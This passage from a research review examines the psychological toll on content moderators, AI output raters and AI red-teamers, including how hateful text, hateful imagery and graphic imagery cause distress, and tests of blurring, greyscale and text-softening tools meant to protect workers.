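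Even scenes without gore could return as intrusive memories. One of the most common was of a woman on a balcony screaming for help because her mother was dying. A hateful image of someone being humiliated might therefore return even if it isn't gory. It is harder to say whether a flag or a caricature would, because the film contained nothing like that.

People also couldn't fully predict what would stay with them. Right after the film, participants listed its worst moments, but 38 per cent of their later intrusive memories came from other parts. The police staff said they could not always tell in advance which material would affect them. A rater who skips the images she expects to be worst may still have intrusive memories of one she thought she could handle.

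Some research suggests that pictures and words come back to mind differently. *Intrusive images and intrusive verbal thoughts are different phenomena* (Jarrett, 2010) describes work in which a distressing film increased intrusive images but not intrusive verbal thoughts, and only the images were linked to mood. The researchers took this as support for psychologist Chris Brewin's theory that people have two memory systems. One stores sensations and brings them back automatically, and the other stores events in context, so that a person can deliberately recall and describe them.

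If this theory is right, a picture should come back to mind more readily than a sentence. But the participants watched a film, so they had far more images than words to remember. To test the theory for text, researchers would have to give people something to read.

Spoken words can return as intrusions. In *Sleep to remember, sleep to protect*, people had an average of 2.24 intrusions in the six days after a distressing film. One participant reported hearing the insults that a man in the film had directed at a woman. This is the closest example in these studies to hateful language returning as an intrusion, though the participant had heard the insults rather than read them.

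### When words become pictures

Listeners can form disturbing images from words alone. In *I see what you're saying*, Krans, Näring and colleagues (2009) played volunteers a spoken account of a traumatic event, and the volunteers later had intrusive images of scenes they had never seen. In *Can Listening to a Verbal Trauma Report Induce Intrusions?*, Daniels, Thielemann and Borg (2024) repeated the experiment with 61 people, who heard a journalist describe the aftermath of road accidents for nearly 12 minutes. Their mood worsened, their anxiety rose, and they had intrusions during the following week.

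Daniels and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who heard an account of an event had about as many intrusions as people who watched the same event on film. They argue that this challenges the idea that all intrusions start with something a person directly saw or felt. If they are right, text may cause intrusions even when it contains no pictures.

But the experiment made mental images more likely. Participants practised by picturing a lemon in detail, then listened with their eyes closed and imagined the accidents as if they were there. Raters read with their eyes open and fill in a form. The sample was also well short of the 102 people the researchers had planned for. The account described injuries, so the findings apply more to written gore than to hate speech, because an insult such as "they are all criminals" gives a reader much less to picture.

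Written gore can have a severe effect. In one of the police interviews, a detective described having one of their first nightmares after reading about the murder of a child, and called the text "probably the worst" material they had dealt with. The detective had learned to distance themselves from images on a screen, but had to create this image in their own head.

Most of the other staff who discussed the type of material found video worse. One technician said that people tend to make up the story behind a single image themselves, whereas a video shows it from beginning to end. The technician found a still image easier than a video because it left gaps to fill in, but the detective found a description worse than a picture for the same reason. The effect of these gaps may depend on what each person imagines.

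Some people form mental images more readily than others, and Gauthier and colleagues cite research linking this tendency to more intrusions and negative emotion. They measured it in their own study of content moderators, but only negative thoughts, ongoing stress and avoidant coping consistently predicted PTSD and depression. The moderators reviewed text, photographs, audio and video, so the study can't show which of these did the most harm.

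### What sets off the memories

Seven of the 22 police staff described flashbacks, often set off by something ordinary. One manager had watched a video of the abuse of a child in a yellow dress, and saw it again in their mind when a girl walked past with a yellow bag. A technician helping a friend look after a baby had a flashback during a nappy change and felt unable to go near the child. Sounds and words, such as a song linked to the abuse or a phrase like those the offenders used, could also set off flashbacks.

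Gauthier and colleagues attribute such reactions to fear learning, in which a harmless detail becomes associated with a frightening event and later brings back the fear. People can learn such fear by watching what happens to others, although watching is less likely to cause lasting illness than being in danger.

If hateful imagery worked the same way, the cue might be a flag, a hand gesture or a style of dress. A rater could see these every day, particularly if the images attack her own community. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the police staff had viewed real abuse, which is far worse than most hateful images.

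Staff found the material harder to bear when they had a personal connection to it. Those with children found child abuse images more difficult, and one person was most affected by the suicide of someone their sibling's age. Identity therefore matters with graphic imagery too, but differently from hate speech. A parent may be upset because a victim resembles their child, while a member of a targeted group may be upset because a hateful image attacks them.

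### Text and video of the same event

Experiments that present the same event as text and as video come closest to isolating the effect of the medium. Dawtry and colleagues give four reasons why video usually has more emotional impact: it is more vivid, it seems more real, the event feels closer, and the suffering can look more severe. A short written account usually describes something that is over, and readers can easily dismiss it as fiction.

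Some research on watching others suffer examines how viewers judge the victim, not how distressed the viewers become. In a well-known experiment from the 1960s, people watched what they thought was live video of a woman receiving electric shocks. Those who believed the shocks would continue rated her as less likeable than those who thought they had ended. One explanation is that people want to believe the world is fair, so they persuade themselves that a victim deserves to suffer.

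Dawtry and colleagues combined 55 results from such experiments and found that people judged victims more harshly when the suffering was more vivid and seemed more real. The studies with more vivid material were also older, so changing attitudes could explain the pattern. They therefore ran two new experiments with materials such as footage of a robbery and a written description of it. Again, the material with more emotional impact made people judge an innocent victim more harshly.

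Imagery could therefore affect raters' attitudes differently from text. Seeing many pictures of a group's suffering might lead a rater to think less of that group. In the experiment by Munzert and colleagues, by contrast, judging hateful posts slightly reduced some participants' anti-Muslim views. But people in the older experiments did not turn against the woman if they knew the shocks were acted, so a rater who knows that a generated victim never existed may have no need to justify the suffering.

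Many generated images also looked artificial. In the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, raters judged 30.9 per cent of one model's harmful images clearly realistic, but only 1.7 per cent of another's. As more models produce convincing images, findings from studies of real footage should become more relevant to raters.

### How raters explain the harm in generated images

The comments that Wang and colleagues collected suggest that hateful and graphic images provoke different emotions. Violent pictures often frightened raters, and torn flesh and missing limbs disgusted them, while stereotypes made them angry. One rater was offended that an image presented a whole group as terrorists, and another asked why a picture of a secretary had to be sexual. A rater who is angry at an injustice may not have any of the symptoms that a PTSD questionnaire measures.

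Raters also seemed to give nudity priority over stereotypes and violence, perhaps because it is easier to identify. If a picture is both sexual and racist, the rater may record only the nudity. An employer that tracked exposure by label would then underestimate how much hateful imagery she had seen.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for moral concerns and found them in 24.4 per cent of raters' comments, but in only 7 per cent of the prompts behind the images. Raters gave higher harm scores when their comments were about care for others, equality or purity, a moral concern closely related to disgust. These results need caution because GPT-4o was unreliable at the task. When the researchers tested it on posts that people had already labelled, it was right about fewer than a third of the posts it flagged for purity.

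Another 168 comments expressed confusion, often about pictures that made no sense. Raters can glance at a clear image and move on, but they may have to study a confusing one to tell whether it shows an injury or a badly drawn hand. A poor image generator can therefore make skimming harder, even if its pictures are less convincing.

Many of these raters also reacted to the prompts, so the study can't separate the effects of words and pictures. A direct comparison would show the same hateful message to some raters as text and to others as a picture, with no gore in either, and record their mood and intrusions for at least a week. Until someone does this, the entries for hateful imagery in the table below are largely inferred from the other two columns.

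| | Hateful text | Hateful imagery | Graphic imagery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to harm | Understanding an attack on a group | Recognising an attack in a symbol, caricature or caption | Seeing injury, death or abuse |
| Speed | As fast as the rater reads, or slower if the text is coded | Immediate for a familiar symbol, slower for a coded meme | Immediate, before the rater can look away |
| Typical after-effect | Low mood, at least for a while | Anger in raters' comments; lasting effects unknown | Fear, disgust and visual intrusions |
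| Role of the rater's identity | Probably large, because the text may attack the rater's own group | Probably similar to text, but barely tested | Matters when a victim or scene resembles the rater's own life |
| Ability to skim | Poor, because the rater has to find implied insults | Poor for memes, better for obvious symbols | Better, but even a glance exposes the rater |
| Strength of evidence | Limited: mostly readers and volunteers, not raters | Very weak: raters' comments and harm scores, with no measure of lasting distress | Strongest: many film experiments and interviews with police, but mostly with real footage |

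## What changes when people must provoke the content themselves?

Provoking harmful output may leave people with guilt and doubts about themselves, on top of whatever they feel when they see it. Some red-teamers describe this, but no published study appears to have compared people who provoked content with people who only read the same content. The main counterevidence is a 2022 Anthropic study, which reported that red-teamers enjoyed the work.

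### The idea of interactional labour

Pendse and colleagues call red-teaming "interactional labor" because red-teamers help create the material they then have to judge. Unlike a moderator, who reads racist posts that strangers wrote, a red-teamer has to write as a racist would to get such a post from the model. The paper is a position paper with no new data.

Red-teamers succeed when they get a model to produce terrible output, and some in the AURA study felt worse about themselves the more they succeeded. Pendse and colleagues explain this partly as moral injury. They also cite the psychologist Tory Higgins, who proposed that people feel guilt, shame or anxiety when the person they seem to be differs from the person they want or ought to be. A red-teamer who thinks of herself as kind may feel this way when she finds that she is good at inventing cruelty.

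Playing a malicious user could also blur a red-teamer's sense of who she is. At a public red-teaming event in 2023, one participant said that people get more interesting results if they use their own experience to attack the system. A red-teamer who does this puts something of herself into the character, and Pendse and colleagues fear that she may find it harder to separate herself from it.

Finally, the work has no natural end, because people can use a model in so many ways that a red-teamer can always look for another fault. She may come to feel that her efforts make little difference. Pendse and colleagues compare this to the compassion fatigue of therapists, who can lose sympathy for others after repeatedly seeing similar suffering. Of the risks, this is the least specific to red-teaming, since moderators' queues don't end either.

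### What red-teamers have said

Pendse and colleagues open with a January 2024 Boston Globe article by two red-teamers, Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer specialising in AI governance (WBUR, 2024). They described a deep emotional toll and expected to remember one image, of a dead face hanging by its hair, for far too long. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) quotes the motto they suggested for red teams: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work."

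The two remarks describe different problems. The memory of the dead face is evidence about graphic imagery, since a moderator could be haunted by the same face. Only the motto is about provocation, because it links doing the job well to having a sinister mind.

Other red-teamers sound less troubled. One quoted by Pendse and colleagues called the work a "strategic dance" with the AI, as if it were a game of skill. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, four red-teamers from Meta asked the audience to be kind to red teams because they deal with some of humanity's worst subjects.

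A handful of accounts can't show how common distress is. Newspapers are more likely to print harrowing stories than dull ones, while confidentiality agreements may keep other red-teamers quiet. Pendse and colleagues write that red-teamers report nightmares, guilt and symptoms of PTSD, but they rely on the Globe article and on AURA, which surveyed only nine red-teamers, some of whom also moderated content.

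### Soldiers, slaughterhouse workers and actors

Pendse and colleagues draw on research into other occupations to argue that doing harm is worse than seeing it. They cite several studies in which American veterans who had killed in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after the researchers accounted for their exposure to violence. This adjustment helps separate the effect of taking part in violence from the effect of witnessing it. They also cite research that links killing animals to depression, anxiety and intrusive thoughts among slaughterhouse workers.

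But soldiers and slaughterhouse workers kill. A red-teamer hurts nobody and is trying to prevent harm, as Pendse and colleagues acknowledge. Whether the comparison holds depends on what causes the guilt. If it comes from knowing that a victim suffered, red-teamers should largely escape it. But if it comes from acting against one's own values, a person who believes that writing a racist insult is always wrong could feel it even when only a machine receives the insult.

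Actors are a better comparison, because they also pretend. Pendse and colleagues describe actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees and developed similar symptoms. Other actors confused a character's thoughts with their own or had nightmares about the character's traumas. These cases suggest that pretending can affect people, but they don't show how often it does. Actors use their voices and bodies and may play one role for weeks, whereas a red-teamer types a few lines and may switch character within the hour.

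Gillespie and colleagues make a similar comparison with undercover police, some of whom experience a "loss of self" after regularly breaking rules for a good cause. This case is also more extreme, because undercover officers deceive real people and are often in danger.

Pendse and colleagues also cite reports of moderators who adopted fringe views after repeated exposure to them. Participants in Munzert and colleagues' experiment showed no such change, but they never had to write as a bigot, so the result is only limited reassurance for red-teamers.

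### An experiment with a virtual victim

Experiments with virtual characters come closer to red-teaming because nobody gets hurt. *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) adapted a 1960s study in which the psychologist Stanley Milgram had people give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks.

Slater and colleagues recruited 34 people at University College London and seated them in a room with a life-sized virtual scene projected on the walls and floor. Each participant tested a virtual woman's memory for pairs of words. Whenever she got one wrong, the participant turned up the voltage and pressed a button to shock her, up to 20 times. Everyone knew that neither the woman nor the shocks were real.

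Twenty-three participants could see and hear the woman throughout. She showed growing discomfort, protested that she had never agreed to this, and slumped forward at the second-to-last shock. The other 11 saw her only during a short introduction. After that, her answers appeared as text, and she never protested.

| | Saw and heard her (23 people) | Text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
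| Stopped early or wanted to | 12 | 1 |
| Bodily signs of stress, such as trembling (median score before and during) | 7.6, then 14.8 | 12.1, then 17.4 |
| Average heart rate at rest, at the start of the test and at the end | 70.2, 74.4, 78.0 | 77.7, 82.0, 78.7 |
| Median wait before a shock when she gave no answer near the end | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |

People who saw the woman often acted as if she could suffer. Two admitted emphasizing the right answer as they read out the choices, to help her, and eight repeated a question when she stopped responding. Some said they had to keep reminding themselves that nothing was really happening. So knowing that a victim is artificial does not always prevent stress.

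The results are much weaker for text, which many red-teamers work with. Pendse and colleagues report that the text-only group also showed significant physiological stress. The group's heart rates rose at the start but were close to the resting level by the end, which looks more like early nerves than growing discomfort. Each shock also came with a loud buzz, and the study had no group that did the same task without giving shocks. The increase in self-reported signs of stress was not statistically significant, although with only 11 people the study could easily have missed a real effect.

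Pendse and colleagues also say that harming virtual characters can cause extended distress. However, the memory test lasted about ten minutes, and the published results cover only that session, so they don't show whether anyone felt bad the next day.

The virtual woman was also the one being hurt, whereas a model that writes a racist joke on request is helping to produce the harm. The red-teamer imagines hurting the people who might read the joke. The experiment is more relevant when she has to bully the chatbot itself, which DeepMind's red-teamers could do at their most aggressive setting. A modern chatbot can object or plead, sometimes aloud. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how people would have reacted if the hidden woman had protested in text.

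A later experiment suggests that a sense of purpose may help. In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) put 40 male students through a similar test with a virtual man. Beforehand, some listed good things about science and what they had in common with scientists, while others did the same exercise about being a student. Signs of stress rose by an average of 15.8 points in the science group and 28.7 in the other. The science group also hesitated longer before the last shocks, so their lower stress doesn't seem to have come from caring less. But the difference in stress is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

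### Anthropic's red-teamers

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, nearly all through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to hold short text conversations with a chatbot and try to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". At each turn they picked the more harmful of two replies, and at the end they rated their own success. They made 38,961 attempts and considered about 35 per cent successful. Discrimination and hate speech were the most common subjects in a sample of 1,000 attempts.

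The researchers report that these red-teamers enjoyed the task and had no significant negative emotions. They base this on surveys and informal feedback, but publish figures only for a second task, in which raters read conversations that others had written and judged whether the attack had worked.

Fifteen of them returned a total of 49 surveys, rating how strongly the task had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very). The negative emotions averaged 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 each for "ashamed", "nervous" and "afraid", and 0.16 for "hostile". The positive ones averaged 1.73 for "attentive", 1.33 for "active", 1.02 for "alert", 0.98 for "determined" and 0.92 for "inspired".

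The negative scores are low on average, but a few people could still have had bad experiences. An average of 0.31 for "upset" could mean that many people felt slightly upset, or that about four of the 49 answers were at the top of the scale and the rest were zero. The higher scores are mostly for words related to concentration, and someone can be attentive and active while doing work they dislike. Comments such as "These tasks are so fun" are better evidence of enjoyment.

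Pendse and colleagues cite the study as showing that red-teamers felt positive about their work, but the people surveyed were raters who had not provoked the content themselves. The survey therefore can't show whether red-teamers feel guilty when they succeed in provoking it. The raters' low score for shame is what the theory of interactional labour would predict. A challenge to the theory would need the same score for Anthropic's red-teamers, which the company did not publish.

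The Sparrow study surveyed both red-teamers and raters, and it gives the theory little support. It recorded a lower rate of complaints about red-teaming than about rating, though the two rates aren't directly comparable. A fairer test would randomly assign people to provoke a model or to read the resulting conversations, then ask both groups about guilt and shame as well as mood.

### Why the accounts may differ

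Anthropic's red-teamers could have enjoyed their work even if red-teaming harms other people, because the conditions were unusually mild.

Participants could choose their own topics and were instructed to stay within their own tolerance for risk. Someone who had lost a relative to suicide could avoid that topic entirely, whereas a professional may have to test a model on whatever her employer assigns.

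Participants who hated the first session also didn't have to come back, and about 50 people made roughly 80 per cent of the attempts. Feedback from those who stayed would naturally be more positive.

Pay may have affected both how people did the work and what they said about it. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, whether or not the chatbot misbehaved, so they had little financial reason to look for the worst possible output. Some reused one template with small changes to finish faster. This gave the researchers poor data, but it probably meant the workers spent less time thinking like a bigot. People who want more paid work also have a reason to sound happy, which may have influenced the reviewer who wrote that they would be "happy to do more of these".

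Short sessions can explain only part of the result. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, and those outside the busiest 50 averaged fewer than 30 attempts each. But the busiest 50 averaged more than 600, which could have taken up to about 60 hours. If repeated provocation wears people down, the signs should have appeared in this group first, but Anthropic didn't report their feelings separately.

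The workers also said they felt motivated by making AI less harmful, which fits the tentative finding about purpose from the virtual-reality experiment. But Selinger and Leong presumably believed in the mission too, and they still found the work painful. The images they saw may explain the difference, since Anthropic's workers dealt only with text.

### How the job arrangement matters

Whether a red-teamer can choose her subjects or quit depends on who she works for. Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research describe several arrangements in an essay that draws on their earlier work but reports no new study. Employees usually have secure jobs, but may be unable to refuse red-teaming work or raise concerns publicly. Staff at outsourcing firms, often overseas, have fewer protections. Outside experts sometimes receive prestige, job opportunities or free use of a model instead of money. Volunteers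 can leave whenever they like, but get only the support that the event's organisers provide. More than 2,000 people took part in a public red-teaming exercise at DEF CON in 2023, and the organisers lowered the technical barriers so that even children could join.

Anthropic's findings probably apply best to volunteers and casual crowdworkers. They are a poor guide to how the work affects employees who red-team full time on assigned subjects, and those employees are also the least free to talk about it.

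Gillespie and colleagues think AI companies are repeating the early history of content moderation. Social media platforms first asked their own engineers to decide what was harmful, and the engineers often underestimated harm to women and minorities. A red team drawn from the same narrow group could make the same mistake. But recruiting more widely can harm the recruits psychologically, because it can mean asking them to turn their own experience of discrimination into test material. A Black red-teamer may have to try to make a model produce abuse of Black people, and may feel pleased when she succeeds.

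Moderation also shows that people may need help without seeking it. Organisers of the DEF CON exercise took it as a good sign that nobody had used the therapists on call. Gillespie and colleagues object that people may stay away because of stigma or because they don't recognise that they need help. At work, they may also fear for their jobs or feel they can't spare the time.

Automation may reduce how much provoking people have to do, but it could make the remaining work worse. Pendse and colleagues expect automated tools to cover familiar kinds of harm and leave people with the stranger and more disturbing ones. Gillespie and colleagues worry that companies will then spend less on the welfare of the few people still doing the work. Neither paper has data on this.

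### Clergy and other outside experts

Companies and researchers increasingly recruit red teamers whose expertise has nothing to do with computers. Mental health professionals, for example, have joined red teams as developers pay more attention to how chatbots respond to people in distress. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report based on 26 interviews and observation of three public events, covers, among other questions, who should take part.

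*Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026) argues that relying on psychologists leaves out much of the world, because most people turn to someone else in a crisis. Lutz and Weyl held a workshop in which 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim faith leaders red-teamed ChatGPT-5. The leaders identified ways the model could harm whole communities, beyond harm to individual users.

The study covers what faith leaders can find, not how the work affects them. Their experience could make the work easier, since many clergy are used to hearing about grief, abuse and suicidal thoughts. They may also need to imagine vulnerable people asking for help more often than malicious users, which should involve less guilt. But a priest or rabbi who writes as a suicidal believer may be thinking of someone they once tried to help. The police staff who viewed distressing evidence found it harder to bear when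 it reminded them of their own lives, and the same could be true of clergy whom a company recruits because they have such memories.

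## Does altering or filtering the content protect people?

In experiments, altering disturbing content before people see it has shown little clear benefit. In the two largest tests, blurring images or removing their colour made no detectable difference to mood or intrusive thoughts. Rewording hateful text made it seem milder but did not improve readers' mood. Having software screen the material instead can spare people a good deal of graphic imagery, but it catches much less of the hateful imagery. Most of the evidence on altered content comes from volunteers and crowd workers who judged human-made material for an hour or less.

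### How the image tools work

If a photograph shows a cook with tomato sauce down his apron, blurring mixes each point's colour with those around it, so the viewer sees a pale figure with a red patch and can't tell sauce from a wound. Greyscale keeps every outline but removes the colour, so the sauce becomes a dark stain. With reveal-on-demand, the picture arrives blurred and the viewer uncovers only as much as she needs. She might move the pointer over the worktop, see a jar of tomatoes, and decide the picture is harmless without uncovering the apron.

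Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, explain why blurring or greyscaling images might help. Colour, especially red, can heighten emotional arousal, and blurring hides wounds, weapons and facial expressions. Facebook lets its moderators blur or greyscale images, but its owner, Meta, gives little detail on how or when they do so.

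### Early results

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan's *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* reports the first test with working moderators, which altered images in a live review queue at Google. According to Lewitzka and colleagues, moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred ones (37 people) for two more. Positive mood rose with greyscale and fell with blurring, which moderators found frustrating. Neither changed negative affect. Everyone saw the unaltered images first, so they knew what had changed and may have expected to feel better. *HateBuffer* wrongly cites the experiment as showing that blurring also improved mood.

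Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested whether blurring works better when people can control it. Workers on Mechanical Turk sorted pictures into sexual, graphic, safe or other. One group saw the original pictures, one saw a fixed medium blur, and one saw a fixed strong blur. Three more groups started with a strong blur and each had a different way to reduce it. One could adjust it with a slider, one could click to remove it from small areas, and one could hover the pointer to lift it temporarily. The published percentages are consistent with 30 to 38 people per group.

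A medium fixed blur lowered people's accuracy on the task by 12 percentage points, and a strong one lowered it by 27. When people could control the blur, their accuracy stayed close to normal. No design significantly changed how long the task took.

The benefits for well-being were inconsistent. People with the slider reported more positive affect than those who saw the original pictures. Of the people with the hover design, 18 per cent thought this kind of work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw the originals. The figure was 51 per cent with the click design, perhaps because uncovering a picture took so many clicks. Negative affect and comfort did not differ significantly between designs.

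The researchers compared many measures across six designs, so a few differences could be due to chance. Each person judged only nine pictures, three of them safe, and none of the categories was hateful imagery. For the exhaustion questions, participants had to imagine doing such work all day.

### Two larger tests that found no benefit

Lewitzka and colleagues registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. For their first study, they recruited 309 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk in 2023. They randomly gave participants unaltered, greyscale or blurred versions of the same 32 pictures, of which 24 were unpleasant and the rest were ambiguous or neutral.

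Participants learned a set of rules based on Facebook's, then decided whether each picture broke a rule and, if so, which one. The seven possible violations included hate speech, torture and violent death. Participants answered questions about their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the pictures came to mind.

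Mood worsened and anxiety rose by similar amounts in all three groups. Using Bayes factors, the researchers calculated that the mood and anxiety results were roughly 17 to 25 times as likely if the format made no difference as if it did, and the number of intrusions about 10 times as likely. These ratios depend on assumptions about how large a real effect would be. The blurred group had about 1.4 times as many intrusions as the group with unaltered pictures, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.94 to 2.12, so the difference could be due to chance.

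In the second study, in 2024, each of the 365 participants chose their own format. Most (255, or 70 per cent) chose unaltered pictures, 59 chose greyscale and 51 chose blurring. Half of those who chose unaltered pictures said they wanted to judge accurately, and a few said they didn't want to leave the details to their imagination.

Choosing an altered format didn't clearly help either. Whether or not people chose one, their anxiety rose and their positive mood fell by similar amounts, and they had about nine intrusions in five minutes. Negative affect rose 0.18 standard deviations less among those who chose altered pictures, but the interval ran from 0.40 less to 0.04 more, so a small benefit is possible but uncertain. They also found their intrusions more distressing (d = 0.31).

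The researchers suspect that more sensitive people chose the altered pictures, which would explain the distressing intrusions. But if those people ended up no more anxious than hardier ones, the blurring or greyscale may have helped them, and comparing the two groups would hide that benefit. The first study avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the formats at random. It found no benefit on average, though it could have missed one limited to a sensitive minority.

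About two thirds of participants who chose greyscale pictures, and half of those who chose blurred ones, said the change had made the task less upsetting. Workers' own reports are therefore a poor test of whether a tool helps, and the tool ratings in the AURA survey have the same weakness.

### Why hiding details may not help

Lewitzka and colleagues suggest that people imagine what they can't see. A blurred figure on the ground may be asleep, but a viewer who imagines a corpse may react as if she had seen one. In the first study, people who saw blurred pictures reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the details (3.76 out of 4). Those who saw greyscale pictures reported putting less effort into imagining the colours (2.80). This fits the earlier finding that a spoken account of an accident can produce intrusive images.

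The evidence for this explanation is still weak. One group answered a question about details and the other about colours, and the researchers did not test what happens when people imagine less. In the second study, people who saw unaltered pictures had a clearer image of them afterwards (3.23 out of 4, compared with 2.84 for those who saw altered ones), so imagination did not fully replace what the altered pictures left out.

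A simpler explanation is that the alterations hid too little. The researchers kept the blur light enough for people to recognise each scene, and they didn't check how well it hid wounds or faces. People who can tell that a picture shows torture may already have seen what upsets them. A stronger blur might hide more, but Das and colleagues found that a strong fixed blur greatly reduced accuracy.

In both of Lewitzka's studies, participants in every format recognised an average of more than 13 of the 14 clearest violations. This doesn't show that blurring preserves accuracy, because the researchers had chosen pictures that people could judge in all three formats and excluded anyone who got more than three of the 14 wrong.

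The task was also much milder than a moderator's job. It used still pictures, and the whole procedure in the first study took about 35 minutes. Few participants had worked as moderators. Lewitzka and colleagues argue that if removing detail doesn't help with fairly mild material, there is reason to doubt that it helps with worse material. However, a benefit too small to detect after 32 pictures might add up over months of work. Participants also had to use one format throughout, so the studies don't show whether adjusting each picture separately would reduce intrusions.

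Other visual effects have shown some promise. *HateBuffer* describes a study of video moderation in which people found that a cartoon effect reduced their negative emotions. Lewitzka and colleagues cite another study in which artistic filters made surgical pictures less repulsive, though participants saw both versions and may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

None of these experiments gives separate results for hateful imagery, where the tools will probably help less. Greyscale doesn't change what a swastika means. Blurring a meme enough to hide the insult also hides what the rater has to judge, so she has to uncover the caption and read it. With generated images, raters sometimes have to work out whether a red patch is blood or paint, and greyscale would make this harder by removing the colour.

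### Hiding and softening hateful words

Hateful text does harm through its meaning, so softening it the way a blur softens an image has to change what the reader understands. *HateBuffer* covers the name of the group under attack, replaces offensive expressions with milder ones, or does both and lets the reader click to see the original. In *Reducing the Emotional Distress of Content Moderators through LLM-based Target Substitution*, Jafari and Allan replaced the group with fictional characters and left the rest of the text unchanged. The table shows what each method might do to an invented complaint about bagpipers.

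| Method | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Original | Bagpipers are pests who ruin every street they move into. |
| Target hidden | [covered] are pests who ruin every street they move into. |
| Wording softened | Bagpipers are a nuisance who disturb every street they move into. |
| Both, with reveal | [covered] are a nuisance who disturb every street they move into. (A click shows either original expression.) |
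| Fictional target | Fauns are pests who ruin every street they move into. |

*HateBuffer* tested its tool on 80 people in South Korea, 11 of whom had experience as moderators. Each person judged 100 real comments from Korean news sites, half of them hateful, and decided whether to keep or delete them. GPT-4o wrote the softened versions. Mood was scored from −24 to 24 as a balance of positive and negative feelings, and higher fatigue scores meant more fatigue.

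| Version (20 people each) | Severity of hateful comments (1 to 5) | Mood before, then after | Fatigue before, then after | Accuracy | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.94 | 12.00, then 1.95 | 2.60, then 9.05 | 0.79 | 18 |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 10.65, then 2.70 | 2.25, then 6.20 | 0.75 | 18 |
| Wording softened | 3.66 | 10.35, then 0.20 | 2.80, then 8.35 | 0.80 | 26 |
| Both, with reveal | 3.58 | 10.35, then −0.30 | 3.75, then 10.50 | 0.79 | 25 |

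All three altered versions made the comments seem less hateful, but none significantly reduced the damage to mood or the rise in fatigue. Accuracy didn't differ significantly either. People who could reveal the originals deleted 71 per cent of the hateful comments, compared with 62 per cent in the group shown the originals, but that difference could be due to chance.

The researchers suggest that the extra time people spent on each comment, and the effort of guessing what it had originally said, cancelled out the benefit of milder wording. This could apply to the two groups that read softened text, who took about 40 per cent longer than the rest. It doesn't explain the result for hidden targets, because that group worked as fast as people reading the originals. The hidden-target group also had the smallest fall in mood and the smallest rise in fatigue. With only 20 people in each group, the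 study would reliably detect only a large benefit, so hiding the target may have helped a little.

Users reported more benefit than their mood scores showed. Three quarters of those who read softened wording said it protected their well-being, and 45 per cent said the same of hidden targets. One person said that hiding the group stopped her from starting to resent it. At least 80 per cent of users said the reveal buttons helped them do the task, but only about a third felt protected by them. Half of the users interviewed clicked them often because they felt responsible for getting the decision right, while one who wanted to avoid stress uncovered the offensive wording only twice.

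Hiding the target sometimes hid the offence itself, because the covered word was a slur. Some people kept comments for this reason, then wanted to delete them when they later reviewed their decisions. Softened wording could also make people stricter. One participant who read it said she often imagined the worst and deleted the comment.

### Distress at each comment or mood afterwards?

Jafari and Allan found that fictional targets reduced distress, which seems to contradict *HateBuffer*. They recruited 25 university students who were women, Muslims or members of the LGBTQ community. Each student judged 20 texts about their own group and 20 about other groups, and half of the texts in each set had fictional targets.

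The students rated how distressing each text was after reading it. With substitution, average distress, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.54 to 0.46 for texts about their own group and from 0.57 to 0.42 for texts about other groups. Substitution therefore seemed to help less when the text attacked the student's own group, where protection matters most, although the difference between the two drops is small enough that it could be chance. Overall accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.72.

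Differences in measurement probably explain part of the disagreement with *HateBuffer*. A rating given right after reading a sentence reflects the sentence as well as the reader's feelings, and an insult to fauns is less distressing than an insult to Muslims. *HateBuffer* also found lower ratings for each comment, though it asked about hatefulness rather than distress. Its disappointing results were for mood and fatigue at the end of the task, and someone can find every comment a little milder but still feel just as low after reading a hundred.

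Jafari and Allan also asked about distress after each session of ten texts. Among the 12 students who answered every question, the median rise in distress since the start was two points after sessions with original texts and one point after sessions with fictional targets. This suggests that the benefit may outlast the individual sentence. The evidence is weak because there were few students and distress from one session could carry over into the next.

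The studies differed in other ways too. Each of Jafari and Allan's students read both kinds of text, which makes small differences easier to detect but also lets them guess the study's purpose. An insult to a fictional creature may also be easier to dismiss than a softened insult to real people. A fair comparison would use both methods on the same comments and measure distress after each comment, at the end of the task and the next day.

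Jafari and Allan also asked language models to predict how distressing people would find the texts. For the texts the students had read, one model predicted that substitution would reduce distress by 30 per cent, but the students' own ratings fell by 18 per cent. A developer who tested a substitution tool only on simulated raters might overestimate how well it protects real ones.

Lost accuracy may be a bigger problem for raters of AI output than for moderators. A moderator usually decides whether to keep or delete a post, so a softened version is good enough if it leads to the right decision. A rater often has to score how severe the output is, and all three versions of *HateBuffer* lowered that score. Fictional targets can also change the correct answer. A rule against attacks on religious groups doesn't cover fauns, so a rater who marks an attack on fauns as harmless may be applying the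 rule correctly. Developers could safely show altered text for a first sort, but someone would still have to read the original before giving a final score.

### Letting machines look instead

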